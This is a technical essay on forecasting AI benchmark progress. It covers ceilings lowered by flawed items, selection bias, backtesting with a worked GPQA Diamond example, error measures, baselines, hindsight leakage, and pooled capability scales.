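The best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%, which is 71% of the way from a floor of zero to a ceiling of 57%. This is past the midpoint of that range but below the midpoint under the nominal ceiling, so a forecaster using the nominal ceiling would have expected several more months of fast gains. Early scores could hardly have revealed the lower ceiling, because a low ceiling and a late start look alike at that stage. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a marketing agency's summary, reports that the corrections raised scores for all models and left the rankings broadly intact. On the corrected Tier 4, the leading model, Fable 5, scored 88%, well above the 60% that the old error rate would allow.

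Estimates of the ceiling on SWE-bench Verified have also come down. The benchmark has 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. In each, the model gets a bug report and has to write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. In its article on the 2025 forecasting survey, Epoch AI estimated that 5–10% of the tasks were flawed and doubted that these flaws explained why the best score had stopped at 80.9%.

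OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives a higher error rate. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six software engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In one, the tests import a function called get_annotation, which the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. The 82 flawed tasks are 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them, the ceiling would be about 84%, and the 80.9% that looked like a puzzling stall would be close to it.

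RE-Bench's ceiling is also uncertain, even though it has no answer key that could be wrong. The benchmark consists of seven open-ended machine-learning problems. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and 1 matches a human expert's solution. Epoch AI averaged the estimated maximum scores for the problems, which range from 1.25 to 2.53, and got 1.82. Another estimate of the ceiling is 1.67. The best score at the end of 2025 was 1.13, which is 62% of the first estimate and 68% of the second. That score covers only five of the seven problems, whose average maximum could be anywhere from 1.54 to 2.03, depending on which five they were.

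Audits tend to come late because weak models fail sound hard questions as well as flawed ones, so auditors cannot tell the two apart from the models' answers. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a method that finds wrong labels using only the record of which models got which questions right. It looks for questions on which success seems to level off below 100% even for very able models, and it works better when more models, and more varied ones, take the test. OpenAI adds that it can now use its models to inspect tasks at a depth that was previously too expensive.

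Difficult benchmarks may also start out with more errors. Keeping only the items that current models fail makes a benchmark harder, but *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of image-recognition benchmarks, shows that this raises the share of wrong labels. The AI judges in that study missed about a third of the wrong labels a human annotator found, so audits that rely on AI alone may overestimate the ceiling.

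Many other benchmarks have had similar problems. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites audits of MMLU, Humanity's Last Exam (a set of expert-level questions) and several agent benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems in 40 of the 60 benchmarks they studied, though some of these problems, such as leaked answers, raise scores.

### Scores above the ceiling

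Subtracting the error rate from 100% understates the ceiling, because models solve some of the flawed tasks. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that it considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model drew on the release notes of Django, the software being fixed, to work out a parameter that the tests required but the description omitted. Adding the 31 tasks to the 84% raises the ceiling to about 90%, which is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that at least one of the models it had tested could solve 87% of the tasks.

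Forecasters predicting the published score should use 90% as the ceiling, because memorised solutions count towards that score. Those interested in programming skill should use 84%, and treat any higher score as a sign of memorisation or lucky guesses.

The problem is clearer in SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Subtracting those tasks would put the ceiling at 70%, but the best score on the 731 public tasks had already risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Human reviewers judged 249 of the public tasks to be broken, leaving 482 sound ones. A score of 80.3% means 587 passes, so the best model passed at least 105 broken tasks. Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests check too little and accept incomplete fixes. But the reviewers named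 this as the main problem in only about 69 tasks, so at least 36 passes must have another explanation.

Flaws can therefore push a score up as well as down, and their combined effect may differ from the sum of their separate effects. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a benchmark for sorting scanned documents by type, found both complications and concluded that adjusting for each defect separately cannot correct a published accuracy. It instead fixed all the defects at once and measured accuracy again. Epoch's rescaling is a reasonable approximation when nearly all the flaws are wrong reference answers that a model would not match by chance, as one would expect in FrontierMath. It is much less reliable for programming benchmarks, where tests can be too strict or too lenient.

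### Why saturated benchmarks favour fast forecasts

Even perfect ceilings would not remove the selection bias toward fast-improving benchmarks in a sample of saturated ones. Suppose researchers launch five benchmarks on the same day, each with a frontier score of 5% and a ceiling of 100%. The logit of each score rises linearly, at rates that range from 0.5 to 2.5 a year. After three years, a forecasting researcher collects the benchmarks on which the frontier has passed 90%. Only two qualify, and their average growth rate is 2.25 a year.

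The table compares two crude rules for predicting the score two years after launch. The fast rule uses a growth rate of 2.25 for every benchmark and predicts 83%. The average rule uses 1.5, the mean of all five, and predicts 51%.

| Growth rate per year | Score after two years | Score after three years | Miss of fast rule | Miss of average rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% | 19% | 70 points | 39 points |
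| 1.0 | 28% | 51% | 55 points | 23 points |
| 1.5 | 51% | 83% | 31 points | 0 points |
| 2.0 | 74% | 96% | 8 points | 23 points |
| 2.5 | 89% | 99% | 6 points | 37 points |

On the two saturated benchmarks, the mean error is 7 points for the fast rule and 30 for the average rule. Across all five benchmarks, the fast rule's mean error rises to 34 points, while the average rule's falls to 24. Testing only on saturated benchmarks would therefore make the fast rule look much more accurate, even though it is less accurate across all five.

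Fitting a separate curve to each benchmark does not remove this bias. OTIS Mock AIME counts as nearly saturated only because growth in its top scores sped up after August 2024, beyond the forecast made that month. A sample of saturated benchmarks includes many whose growth sped up after the forecast and few whose growth slowed, so an ordinary trend line will look too cautious when tested on it.

The remedy is to choose benchmarks by launch date, such as every benchmark from 2022 and 2023 that meets some standard of size and quality, and to keep those that have not saturated. In the example, the benchmark that has reached only 19% after three years can still be used to test forecasts for one, two and three years after launch. It cannot show when the score will reach 90%, so a forecast of that date can be marked wrong if the date fell within the three years but cannot yet be judged if it is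 later. Slow benchmarks are fairly common. In the study by Akhtar and colleagues, 45% of the benchmarks more than five years old fall short of high saturation, although some of these may have high scores that still differ between models.

This only partly solves the problem. Akhtar and colleagues required a current leaderboard and, for benchmarks taken from developers' reports, at least five appearances, so their set would not include a benchmark that researchers tried and dropped. Developers may also prefer to report benchmarks on which their models have improved. To include dropped benchmarks, a forecaster would have to draw up the list from papers published at the time of launch, and many of those benchmarks would have no recent scores. The ceiling of an unsaturated benchmark is also usually unknown. A best score that has stopped rising at 51% may be about half the ceiling or, as on the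 first version of FrontierMath, close to it.

Benchmarks from the same years are not independent tests of a forecasting method. In Krakauer's data, a single underlying factor accounts for 90% of the variation in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks, and for 77% once the general upward trend is removed. A new kind of model tends to raise scores on many benchmarks at once, so twenty benchmarks from 2023 would provide far fewer than twenty independent tests of how a method handles a sudden change in the growth rate. Including benchmarks launched in several different years helps, though the older series tend to have fewer scores.

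## How to run a backtest on a saturated benchmark

Fitting the curve takes minutes. Most of the work in a backtest lies in finding out what people knew at the forecast origin and keeping everything else out. The procedure is:

1. Choose the benchmarks by a fixed rule, such as launch year and size, before looking at their curves, to limit selection bias.
2. Decide which methods, thresholds and horizons to test, also in advance.
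3. Pick a forecast origin and rebuild the frontier from the scores that were public by then.
4. Set a floor and a ceiling, using only what people knew at the origin.
5. Fit the curve. Forecast the score on a later date and also the date when the frontier will reach a threshold, because a method can do well on one and badly on the other.
6. Record the errors, move the origin forward and go back to step 3.

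### Rebuilding the frontier

A model's score depends on how it was tested. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* reports that Claude 3 Opus scored 50.4% on GPQA Diamond when it answered each question once with no examples, and 59.5% when the company gave it five examples and took the most common of 32 answers. A forecaster who mixes the two kinds of result can record a nine-point gain even though the model has not changed.

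*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026), an audit of the data behind AI forecasts, treats every result as a dated event tied to a benchmark version, a prompting method, a computing budget and a judge. Corrections are separate events with their own dates, so a forecaster can leave out any that came after the forecast origin.

Live databases are less convenient for backtests. Epoch AI's *AI Benchmarking Hub* offers downloadable data and example scripts for tracking the best model on a benchmark over time, but Epoch changes the data as it learns more. When a model has scores on both versions of FrontierMath, Epoch now uses only the score from the corrected version in its capability index. That is the right choice for measuring capability, but a backtest needs the old scores because they were the only ones a forecaster had in 2025.

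Joining the old version of a benchmark to the new one does not solve the problem either, because the switch alone could make growth appear to change. Costa compared seven AI systems on two versions of METR's time horizon, a measure of how long a task AI can complete. On a logarithmic scale, gaps between systems were about 1.2 times as large on the new version as on the old one, though with so few systems this factor is uncertain (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39).

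Each score also needs two dates. The model's release date determines where the score goes on the time axis, and the score's publication date determines whether a forecaster at the forecast origin could have seen it. These dates can be months apart because people often test old models on new benchmarks. In Epoch AI's data, the first two frontier scores on GPQA Diamond belong to models from June and July 2023, but the benchmark came out in November.

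The floor is usually easy to set because it follows from the number of answer options. A weak model can still score below it. Epoch AI reports a score of 13% for one version of Mistral 7B on GPQA Diamond, where guessing would earn 25%, and explains that answers in the wrong format get no credit. Scores below the floor have no logit, so the fit has to start with the first frontier score above it.

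The forecaster should set the ceiling at its nominal value unless someone had published a better estimate by the forecast origin. Pimpale and colleagues set it at 100% for every benchmark except RE-Bench, where they used 1.67, based on estimates by the benchmark's makers. A backtest on the original FrontierMath may use the 57% ceiling only for origins after Epoch's announcement in May 2026.

### Moving the origin

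In expanding-window testing, each new forecast origin adds data to the training set and removes none. Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models by release date and split them into four groups of about equal size. They fitted their curves to the first group to forecast the second, to the first two to forecast the third, and to the first three to forecast the fourth. When they tested complete forecasting methods, they counted errors only for frontier models and skipped any group without a frontier model. They note that so few data points make the errors noisy.

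A backtest has to repeat every step that uses data at every origin. Some of the methods Pimpale and colleagues tested use a general capability measure, a weighted combination of benchmark scores, as an intermediate step. When they tested that measure on its own, they recalculated the weights from the data available in each window and left out the benchmark they were forecasting. Weights calculated once from the full dataset would have let later results influence the earliest forecasts.

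With a single benchmark, the simplest method is to move the forecast origin forward one frontier score at a time. Successive forecasts then share most of their data, so six origins provide much less evidence than six separate benchmarks would.

### GPQA Diamond, one score at a time

GPQA Diamond is a convenient example because Epoch AI tested all the models itself. It has 198 questions with four options each, so guessing gives a floor of 25%. It has also saturated. The top score on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard is 95.45%, and Vals no longer tests new models on the benchmark. The calculation below is original and shows how a backtest works, but because it covers only one benchmark, it is very weak evidence of how accurate such forecasts usually are.

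The task is to forecast when the frontier will reach 85%. In Epoch AI's runs, it did so on 9 July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4 (87.0%). Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 84.8% a month earlier, so a forecaster working with rounded scores would put the crossing in June.

With a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 100%, the logit of a score p becomes

L(p) = ln((p − 0.25)/(1 − p))

The first three frontier scores are 31% (GPT-4, 13 June 2023), 35% (Claude 2, 11 July) and 42% (GPT-4 Turbo, 6 November). Their logits are −2.44, −1.87 and −1.23, at 0, 0.9 and 4.8 months after the first score. The average time is 1.9 months and the average logit is −1.85. The slope of the least-squares line is

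Σ(tᵢ − t̄)(Lᵢ − L̄)/Σ(tᵢ − t̄)² = 2.95/12.96 = 0.228 per month

where t̄ and L̄ are the averages. The logit of 85% is ln(0.60/0.15) = 1.39, which is 3.23 above the average. At 0.228 a month, the line needs 14.2 months to climb that far, counted from month 1.9. That gives month 16.1, or mid-October 2024, almost nine months too early.

The table repeats this for every origin up to the eighth frontier score. The horizon is the time from the latest score to 9 July 2025.

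| Scores used | Latest score | Origin | Horizon | Forecast date for 85% | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42% | November 2023 | 20 months | October 2024 | 8.8 months early |
| 4 | 47% | February 2024 | 16 months | March 2025 | 3.5 months early |
| 5 | 49% | May 2024 | 14 months | July 2025 | 0.1 months late |
| 6 | 54% | June 2024 | 13 months | July 2025 | 0.4 months late |
| 7 | 62% | September 2024 | 10 months | July 2025 | 0.3 months late |
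| 8 | 77% | December 2024 | 7 months | May 2025 | 1.4 months early |

The forecast from five scores misses by about two days, which is luck. The same line predicts 70% for 17 December 2024, when OpenAI's o1 scored 77%, and 78% for late March 2025, when the best score was 84%. Scores rose above the line when reasoning models arrived, then improved slowly enough for the line to catch up at 85%. For a threshold of 77%, the same forecast would have been almost three months late.

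The forecast from three scores fails because its slope is 2.7 a year, much steeper than the 1.7 to 2.0 of the later fits. Near the floor, a few questions make a big difference to the logit. If GPT-4 had scored 34% instead of 31%, or six more right answers out of 198, the forecast would have moved five months, to March 2025. Epoch AI gives standard errors of 2 to 3 points for its GPQA Diamond scores, so a change of that size could easily be noise.

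The average error over the six origins is 2.4 months, but that describes none of the forecasts well. The error is much larger with three scores and smaller with five, six or seven. A forecaster who used the same method and benchmark but started with the fifth score would report an average of about half a month. A report should therefore list results by the number of scores seen, the highest score seen and the horizon.

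On one benchmark with a fixed threshold, these quantities change together. In each successive row of the table, the forecaster has more scores, the highest score is further up the curve, and the target is closer, so we can't tell which of these made the forecasts better. Separating their effects requires several benchmarks, including some where developers released many models early and some where they released few. It also helps to keep the horizon constant, for example by always forecasting the score 12 months ahead.

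None of these forecasts could have been made on the dates in the table, because Epoch AI dates scores by model release, not by when it ran the tests. A forecaster in June 2024 had only the scores published by then, including 35.7% for GPT-4 and 50.4% for Claude 3 Opus in Anthropic's model card, and 53.6% for GPT-4o and 59.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*. All four are 3 to 5 points above Epoch's results for the same models.

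If the forecaster places each model at its release date, a line through the four published scores reaches 85% in July 2025, the same month as the line through Epoch's six. The published scores are higher, but this hardly affects the forecast. If the forecaster places each score at its publication date instead, the line reaches 85% in January 2025. Almost all of the difference comes from GPT-4, whose score moves from June to November 2023, which shortens the early rise to seven months. The two dates are nearly the same for the other models. Epoch dates Claude 3 Opus to 29 February 2024, four days before the announcement reported in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic debuts Claude 3 model series with ‘near-human’ capabilities in some areas* (2024).

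### Measuring the error

The most obvious measure is the error in score points, e = p − p̂, where p is the actual score and p̂ the forecast. To summarise n forecasts, people often use the root mean squared error:

RMSE = √((e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²)/n)

Squaring gives large misses more weight. The same formula works for errors in months. For the six forecasts in the table, it gives 3.9 months, well above the plain average of 2.4, and most of that comes from the first forecast.

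Errors in percentage points are small near the floor and the ceiling, whatever the method. The forecast from three GPQA Diamond scores gives 87% for 6 November 2024, when the frontier was 62%, so it is 25 points too high. For 9 July 2025 it gives 97.5%, which is only 10.5 points too high. The error shrank because the forecast was already near the ceiling while the frontier kept rising, not because the forecast had improved.

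Measuring the error in logits, L(p) − L(p̂), solves this problem. On this scale, the same forecast's error grows in size from 1.6 to 1.8 between the two dates. But logits exaggerate noise at the ends of the curve. One more right answer on GPQA Diamond raises the logit by 0.03 near the midpoint and by 0.12 near 95%. Logits also depend on the assumed ceiling, and the error is undefined if a model scores above it.

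Forecast error is easiest to use for planning when it is measured in months, as the forecast date minus the actual date. It equals the gap in logits divided by the slope of the forecast line, so the same gap is a larger error in months on a benchmark where scores rise slowly. A gap of 0.5 logits is three and a half months at a slope of 1.7 logits a year and 12 months at a slope of 0.5.

Measuring error in months also hides the frontier's jumps. The frontier went from 62% to 77% on the day OpenAI released o1, so every threshold from 63% to 77% has the same crossing date. For some forecasts, the error in months is undefined, either because the fitted curve never reaches the threshold or because the frontier has not reached it yet. Leaving these cases out makes a method look better than it is, so they need their own line in the results.

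None of these measures takes account of how confident the forecaster was. For a forecast that gives a range, one can use the interval score. If the forecaster states a range from l to u that should contain the outcome y with probability 1 − α, then

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the range)

where the distance is zero if y falls inside. Lower is better. Suppose two forecasters give 80% intervals for a score that turns out to be 87%. The first says 75% to 85%, and gets 10 for the width plus 10 × 2 for the miss, or 30 in total. The second says 70% to 95% and gets 25. A forecaster who says 0% to 100% can never miss but gets 100.

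The interval score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get the best score on average by stating what they really believe. A bad score can come from a wide range or from a miss, so a backtest should also report coverage, the share of outcomes inside the intervals. Costa asks anyone who publishes a dated AI forecast to also supply a backtest, with rules fixed beforehand, that uses proper scoring rules or coverage. Coverage is a crude measure on a single benchmark, since one surprise, such as the arrival of reasoning models, can push several outcomes out of their intervals at once.

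Some forecasts are probabilities, such as a 70% chance that the frontier will pass 85% within a year. These are usually graded with the Brier score, (q − y)², where q is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that this score has much the same flaw as errors in points. In its example, 50 questions have a 50% chance of a yes and 50 have a 5% chance. A forecaster who gets every rare event right but knows only the average for the other questions scores 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but is moderately good at the 50% questions does better, scoring about 0.10. In a benchmark backtest, questions such as whether a frontier at 5% will pass 90% within three months would similarly add very little to anyone's score.

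### Baselines

An error of 10 points means little without a comparison, so a method should have to beat some cheap alternatives.

The simplest baseline is to predict no change. The next simplest is a straight line through the raw scores, without logits, a floor or a ceiling. The table compares both with the S-curve (the line through the logits, converted back to scores) on GPQA Diamond, with each forecast made for 12 months after its origin. The table omits the eighth origin because Epoch AI's data stop in September 2025.

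| Scores used | Date forecast | Actual frontier | S-curve | Straight line | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | November 2024 | 62% | 87% | 68% | 42% |
| 4 | February 2025 | 80% | 83% | 69% | 47% |
| 5 | May 2025 | 84% | 81% | 69% | 49% |
| 6 | June 2025 | 85% | 83% | 73% | 54% |
| 7 | September 2025 | 87% | 88% | 81% | 62% |

With three scores, the S-curve is off by 25 points, which is less accurate than even the forecast of no change, off by 20. With four or more scores, it is more accurate than both baselines every time, and is off by 1 to 3 points while the straight line is off by 6 to 15.

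The comparison is closer for the date of reaching 85%. The no-change forecast is useless here because it implies that the frontier never reaches that score. The straight line misses by 0.2 months with three scores, 8.0 with five and less than 0.1 with eight. That is an average of 2.7 months, against 3.4 for the S-curve at the same three origins. With four, six and seven scores, however, the straight line is between four and seven months late. Over all six origins, the S-curve is more accurate, with an average miss of 2.4 months against 3.9 for the straight line. A backtest limited to the origins with three, five and eight scores would have led a forecaster to choose the straight line instead.

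Another baseline uses the average path of earlier benchmarks. The forecaster takes the average slope b̄ on benchmarks that had finished rising before the origin, and applies it to the latest score on the new one:

forecast date = t₀ + (L* − L₀)/b̄

Here t₀ and L₀ are the date and logit of the latest score, and L* is the logit of the threshold. This method needs only one score from the new benchmark, so it is the baseline to beat when data are scarce. If a method that fits a slope to three scores cannot do better than the borrowed slope, the three scores have added no useful information about the growth rate.

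For example, a slope of 1.6 a year and GPT-4 Turbo's score of 42% give a forecast date 1.63 years after November 2023, in late June 2025. That is half a month too early, compared with almost nine months for the fitted line. But the slope comes from OTIS Mock AIME scores up to July 2024, so nobody could have used it in November 2023. A fair backtest would need a slope from curves completed before that date.

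### Leaks from hindsight

Borrowing that slope is a small example of leakage, in which information from after the origin gets into the forecast. Paleka and colleagues studied leakage in tests of language models that predict world events. They compare a backtest to a question from a time traveller. If a traveller from 2035 who knows the answer asks whether people will find alien life before 2040, the answer must be yes, because a "no" could not be confirmed until 2040. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set and at least 10% in another revealed the answer in roughly this way.

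A backtest on saturated benchmarks reveals part of the answer if it asks when the frontier will reach 90%. Every benchmark in the sample has reached 90%, so a forecaster who knows how the sample was drawn can rule out "never" and any date after the backtest is run. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer can already be checked. The question "Will the frontier reach 90% within 24 months of the forecast origin?" meets this condition if the 24 months are over and the sample includes benchmarks where the answer is no.

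Setting the ceiling from today's leaderboard also leaks later information into a backtest, though less obviously, so the test no longer measures what a forecaster could have done at the time. With eight scores and a ceiling of 100%, the forecast for GPQA Diamond is 1.4 months early. A forecaster who has seen today's leaderboard might set the ceiling at 95%, which reduces the error to 0.3 months. With five scores, the same change turns an almost perfect forecast into one that is 1.9 months late.

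A ceiling estimated from the finished curve can also be wrong. Krakauer estimated a ceiling of 92% for GPQA Diamond from scores up to December 2025, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a model from February 2026, tops Vals AI's list with 95.45%.

Choosing the curve that fitted best in the end is also a leak, as is choosing any other setting by its results. Setting the floor at zero is a mistake on a four-option test, yet it improves the forecast based on three GPQA Diamond scores from 8.8 months early to 2.0 months late. With five scores, the same floor makes the forecast a year late. Someone who tried both floors at the first origin and kept the more accurate one would have adopted the wrong setting. Paleka and colleagues describe a related problem in contests among many forecasters, where the winner is probably overrated because bold guesses that happen to come true beat careful ones. They suggest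 testing on several separate periods, with different origins as well as different outcomes. For benchmark forecasts, at least one period should end before September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. Otherwise the whole test may depend on how each method handled that one event.

Later revisions are harder to spot. Paleka and colleagues mention the energy company Enron, which in 2002 drastically restated its earnings for 1998 to 2001. Many financial databases now hold only the restated figures, so a trading strategy tested on them uses numbers that no trader had at the time. Paleka and colleagues also found that search engines' date filters are unreliable, partly because websites update pages without changing the publication date. An archived copy of a leaderboard is therefore safer than a current page with an old date.

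A language model used to make the forecasts may have read about the outcome in training, even if the outcome came after the model's stated training cutoff. Paleka and colleagues told a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 that its cutoff was November, and it gave the date of a November 2023 meeting between the American and Chinese presidents. They could not rule out a lucky guess, since October press reports had discussed a possible meeting. The model's release date is a safer limit, provided that the model has no search tool and nobody has updated its instructions since. For a benchmark that saturated in 2025, that means using a model released before the forecast origin, which will usually be a much weaker forecaster than current models.

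## Published backtests of forecasting methods

Forecasters would benefit most from a study of how forecast error changes with the number of early scores across many saturated benchmarks, but none appears to exist. The closest is the backtest by Pimpale and colleagues, which compares six methods on six benchmarks but ends before any of the benchmarks saturated. Other studies test parts of the problem, such as how well a model's scores on some benchmarks predict its score on another.

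### One step or two

A one-step forecast goes straight from an input x to a score:

p = σ(w₀ + w₁x)

The input is either a model's release date or the logarithm of its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. With the release date as input, the curve is an ordinary logistic with a ceiling of 100%. Pimpale and colleagues fit it only to frontier models.

A two-step forecast first predicts a general capability measure z and then converts it into a benchmark score:

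z = c₀ + c₁x

p = σ(e₀ + e₁z)

They fit the first equation to frontier models. They fit the second to all models because they expect capability and score to be related in the same way for weak and strong models.

Putting the first equation into the second gives

p = σ((e₀ + e₁c₀) + e₁c₁x)

which is again a logistic curve in x. So the two approaches assume the same shape, and the difference is in the data that fix the growth rate. In a one-step forecast from the date, the growth rate comes from a handful of record scores on one benchmark. In a two-step forecast it is the product of c₁, which comes from a general measure of progress, and e₁, which comes from every model tested on the benchmark.

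The study uses two capability measures. One is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. As in chess, winning raises the rating. The other is the first principal component of the benchmark scores, a weighted sum whose weights are chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. This method comes from Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto's 2024 work on observational scaling laws, where the component explained about 80% of the variance in benchmark scores. This measure saturates when its benchmarks do. Elo ratings have no ceiling, but they are meaningful only relative to the other models in the pool.

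### Errors on 38 models

All 38 models have downloadable weights and appeared on a public leaderboard with six benchmarks: IFEval (following instructions), BIG-Bench Hard, the hardest problems from MATH, GPQA, MuSR (multistep reasoning) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU). The table gives each method's RMSE, in percentage points, on frontier models over the three expanding windows described earlier.

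| Route to the benchmark score | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct (one step) | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Via Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Via first principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

When forecasts start from the date, using either capability measure (the principal component or Elo) lowers the error, and the principal component lowers it by about a third. When they start from compute, the principal component lowers the error slightly, but Elo raises it a lot. Since Elo works well with the date, the added error probably comes from the line from compute to Elo.

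I would not read much into the exact order of the methods. The three test groups contain only about 20 new records across all six benchmarks, going by the dates and scores in the study's appendix, and several of those records belong to the same model. Llama 3 70B, from April 2024, raised the record on IFEval from 60% to 81% and on the MATH problems from 7% to 25%. A method's error therefore depends heavily on how well it predicted that one model's scores.

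Some scores are also suspect. Qwen2.5-72B is listed at 1% on the MATH problems, while its predecessor Qwen2-72B is listed at 38%. A grading or formatting failure seems much more likely than a real drop in ability. A frontier fit excludes such a low score, but the second step of a two-step forecast includes it because that step uses all models.

In a separate test, the researchers used each new model's actual capability measure, so only the benchmark score had to be predicted. Across all models, not just frontier ones, the error was 6.8 points with the principal component, 8.0 with Elo, 10.2 with compute and 14.6 with the release date. The release date does worst because small, weak models are released alongside large ones. It does better in frontier forecasts, which exclude the small models.

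The date is also easier to get than a compute estimate. Costa found no public compute estimate for 19 of 27 closed models, including all those in the sample from 2026. Pimpale and colleagues based their forecasts on date via Elo, even though that method came second, because nearly all public frontier models have an Elo rating. It predicted a score of 87% on SWE-bench Verified for the start of 2026, about six points above the best score at the end of 2025.

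The study compares the six methods with one another but not with a forecast of no change. In a rough calculation from the appendix scores, predicting that each record will stay where it was at the end of the training data gives an average error of about 6 points across benchmarks and windows. Pooling all the errors before taking the square root gives 8 to 12 points, depending on where the groups divide and how one treats ties. The first figure is lower than the error of any of the six methods, and the second is about equal to those of the best two. These figures are approximate because the appendix scores are rounded, but the backtest is weak evidence that any of the methods beats a no-change forecast over a few months.

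### Short windows

Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence about longer periods, because there are few frontier models and some test windows last only two months. All 38 models came out between March 2023 and September 2024. However the models are grouped, no forecast reaches more than about five months past its training data.

A two-month test can hardly distinguish a good growth rate from a bad one, because an error in the rate adds up over time. If the rate is wrong by 0.3 logits a year, the forecast is off by 0.05 logits after two months, which is about one point near the midpoint. After two years it is off by 0.6 logits, or about 15 points.

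The study's own data show this on MMLU-Pro. The first group of models contains five frontier scores, which rise from 21% in March 2023 to 41% in November. A straight line through their logits, with a floor of zero as in the study, gives these forecasts:

| Date | Months ahead | Forecast | Best score in the data | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3 | 48% | 45% | 3 points |
| April 2024 | 6 | 56% | 52% | 4 points |
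| June 2024 | 7 | 61% | 54% | 7 points |
| September 2024 | 11 | 71% | 56% | 15 points |

The forecast looks good when judged in February or April, but by September it has missed by 15 points, even though the method hasn't changed. An expanding-window test would never include the last two rows, because the forecaster would have refitted the line by then.

The benchmarks were also far from saturated. The best scores among the 38 models were 87% on IFEval, 73% on BIG-Bench Hard, 56% on MMLU-Pro, 51% on MuSR and 38% on both GPQA and the MATH problems. The backtest therefore barely tested the upper bend of the S-curve, where the choice of ceiling matters most. The study set the floor for GPQA at zero, although guessing scores 25% and the best model was not far above that. The record on MuSR dates from early 2024, and the last two groups contain no frontier model to test. The data end just as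 the first reasoning models arrived, so the backtest doesn't show how the methods handle a jump like the one on OTIS Mock AIME.

### Borrowing the pace from other benchmarks

Two-step methods are one way of pooling, which means using scores on other benchmarks to make up for a lack of scores on the one being forecast. The capability model described earlier shows why this should help. With frontier capability k = k₀ + gt, the logit of the score on a benchmark is

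L(t) = a(k₀ + gt − d)

The pace g and the starting level k₀ are the same for every benchmark, so dozens of older ones can supply them. Only the difficulty d and the slope a belong to the new benchmark. If older benchmarks also give a reasonable value for a, the new one need only supply its difficulty, and in principle a single score is enough for that:

d = k − L/a

where k is the capability of the model that earned the score.

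On the imaginary 200-question benchmark, the frontier truly reaches 90% in month 38.6, and three scores from months 0, 4 and 8 gave a range of month 28 to 64. Suppose the forecaster has only the month 8 score of 8.3%, but knows that growth rates on similar benchmarks average 0.15 a month with a standard deviation of 0.03. The logit has to rise by 4.6 to reach 90%, which takes until month 34 at a rate of 0.18 a month and until month 46 at 0.12. Noise in the single score adds less than two months either way, so one score and a borrowed growth rate give a narrower range than the three scores alone.

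This depends on how much growth rates really differ between benchmarks. If their standard deviation were 0.064, the borrowed rate would be no more precise than the rate estimated from the three early scores. A sensible compromise is to average the two rates, weighting each by 1/s², where s is its standard error. If the borrowed rate has s = 0.03, the weight on the benchmark's own rate rises from 18% with three early scores (s = 0.064) to 71% with six scores up to month 20 (s = 0.019), so pooling matters most at the start.

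There is decent evidence that benchmarks share a common factor. Ruan and colleagues found that it explained 80% of the variation in their data, and *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports 74.5% for the first factor in its data. The weakness of pooling benchmarks is that their common growth rate can change for all of them at once. A forecaster who pooled twenty benchmarks in August 2024 would have precisely estimated a growth rate that was about to become outdated.

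### Epoch AI's capability scale

Ho and colleagues pooled scores most extensively, fitting their capability model to 1,324 scores at once, with one value of k for each model and one value each of a and d for each benchmark. They kept only models with scores on more than three benchmarks, because the scale depends on overlap in the benchmarks each model was tested on. If model A was tested on benchmarks 1 and 2, and model B on 2 and 3, benchmark 2 links benchmarks 1 and 3.

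The equation alone does not determine the scale, because adding the same amount to every k and d changes no predicted score, and neither does doubling every k and d while halving every a. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande to 0 and its slope to 1. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI keeps up to date, also fixes two values, but chooses them to make the scores easier to read. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026).

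For their forecasting test, Ho and colleagues projected frontier capability in a straight line from the start of September 2024. They describe the line as slightly too low over the following year. Their published estimates give a rough idea of how large the error could be. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a capability of 1.81 in June 2024, and GPT-5 reached 2.65 in August 2025. Growth at the long-run average of 0.55 a year would have given 2.43, a shortfall of 0.22. Growth at 0.35 a year, their estimate of the pace before April 2024, would have given 2.21, a shortfall of 0.44. These shortfalls equal roughly five to ten months of average progress. On GPQA Diamond, where the logit rose by about 1.8 a year, that would be an error of 13 to 26 points near the middle of the curve.

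This tested the capability line, not forecasts for any single benchmark. Ho and colleagues mention that the line could be used for benchmarks with few scores, but add that extrapolating a benchmark's own data may be better when a single capability number doesn't fit it well. SWE-bench Verified is one such benchmark, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores higher on it than the scale predicts and Gemini 2.0 Flash scores lower. They also think the scale overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models still score near the floor on them. This is a problem for pooling, because difficulty is the one thing that must be estimated from the new benchmark, and overestimating it makes the forecast too late.

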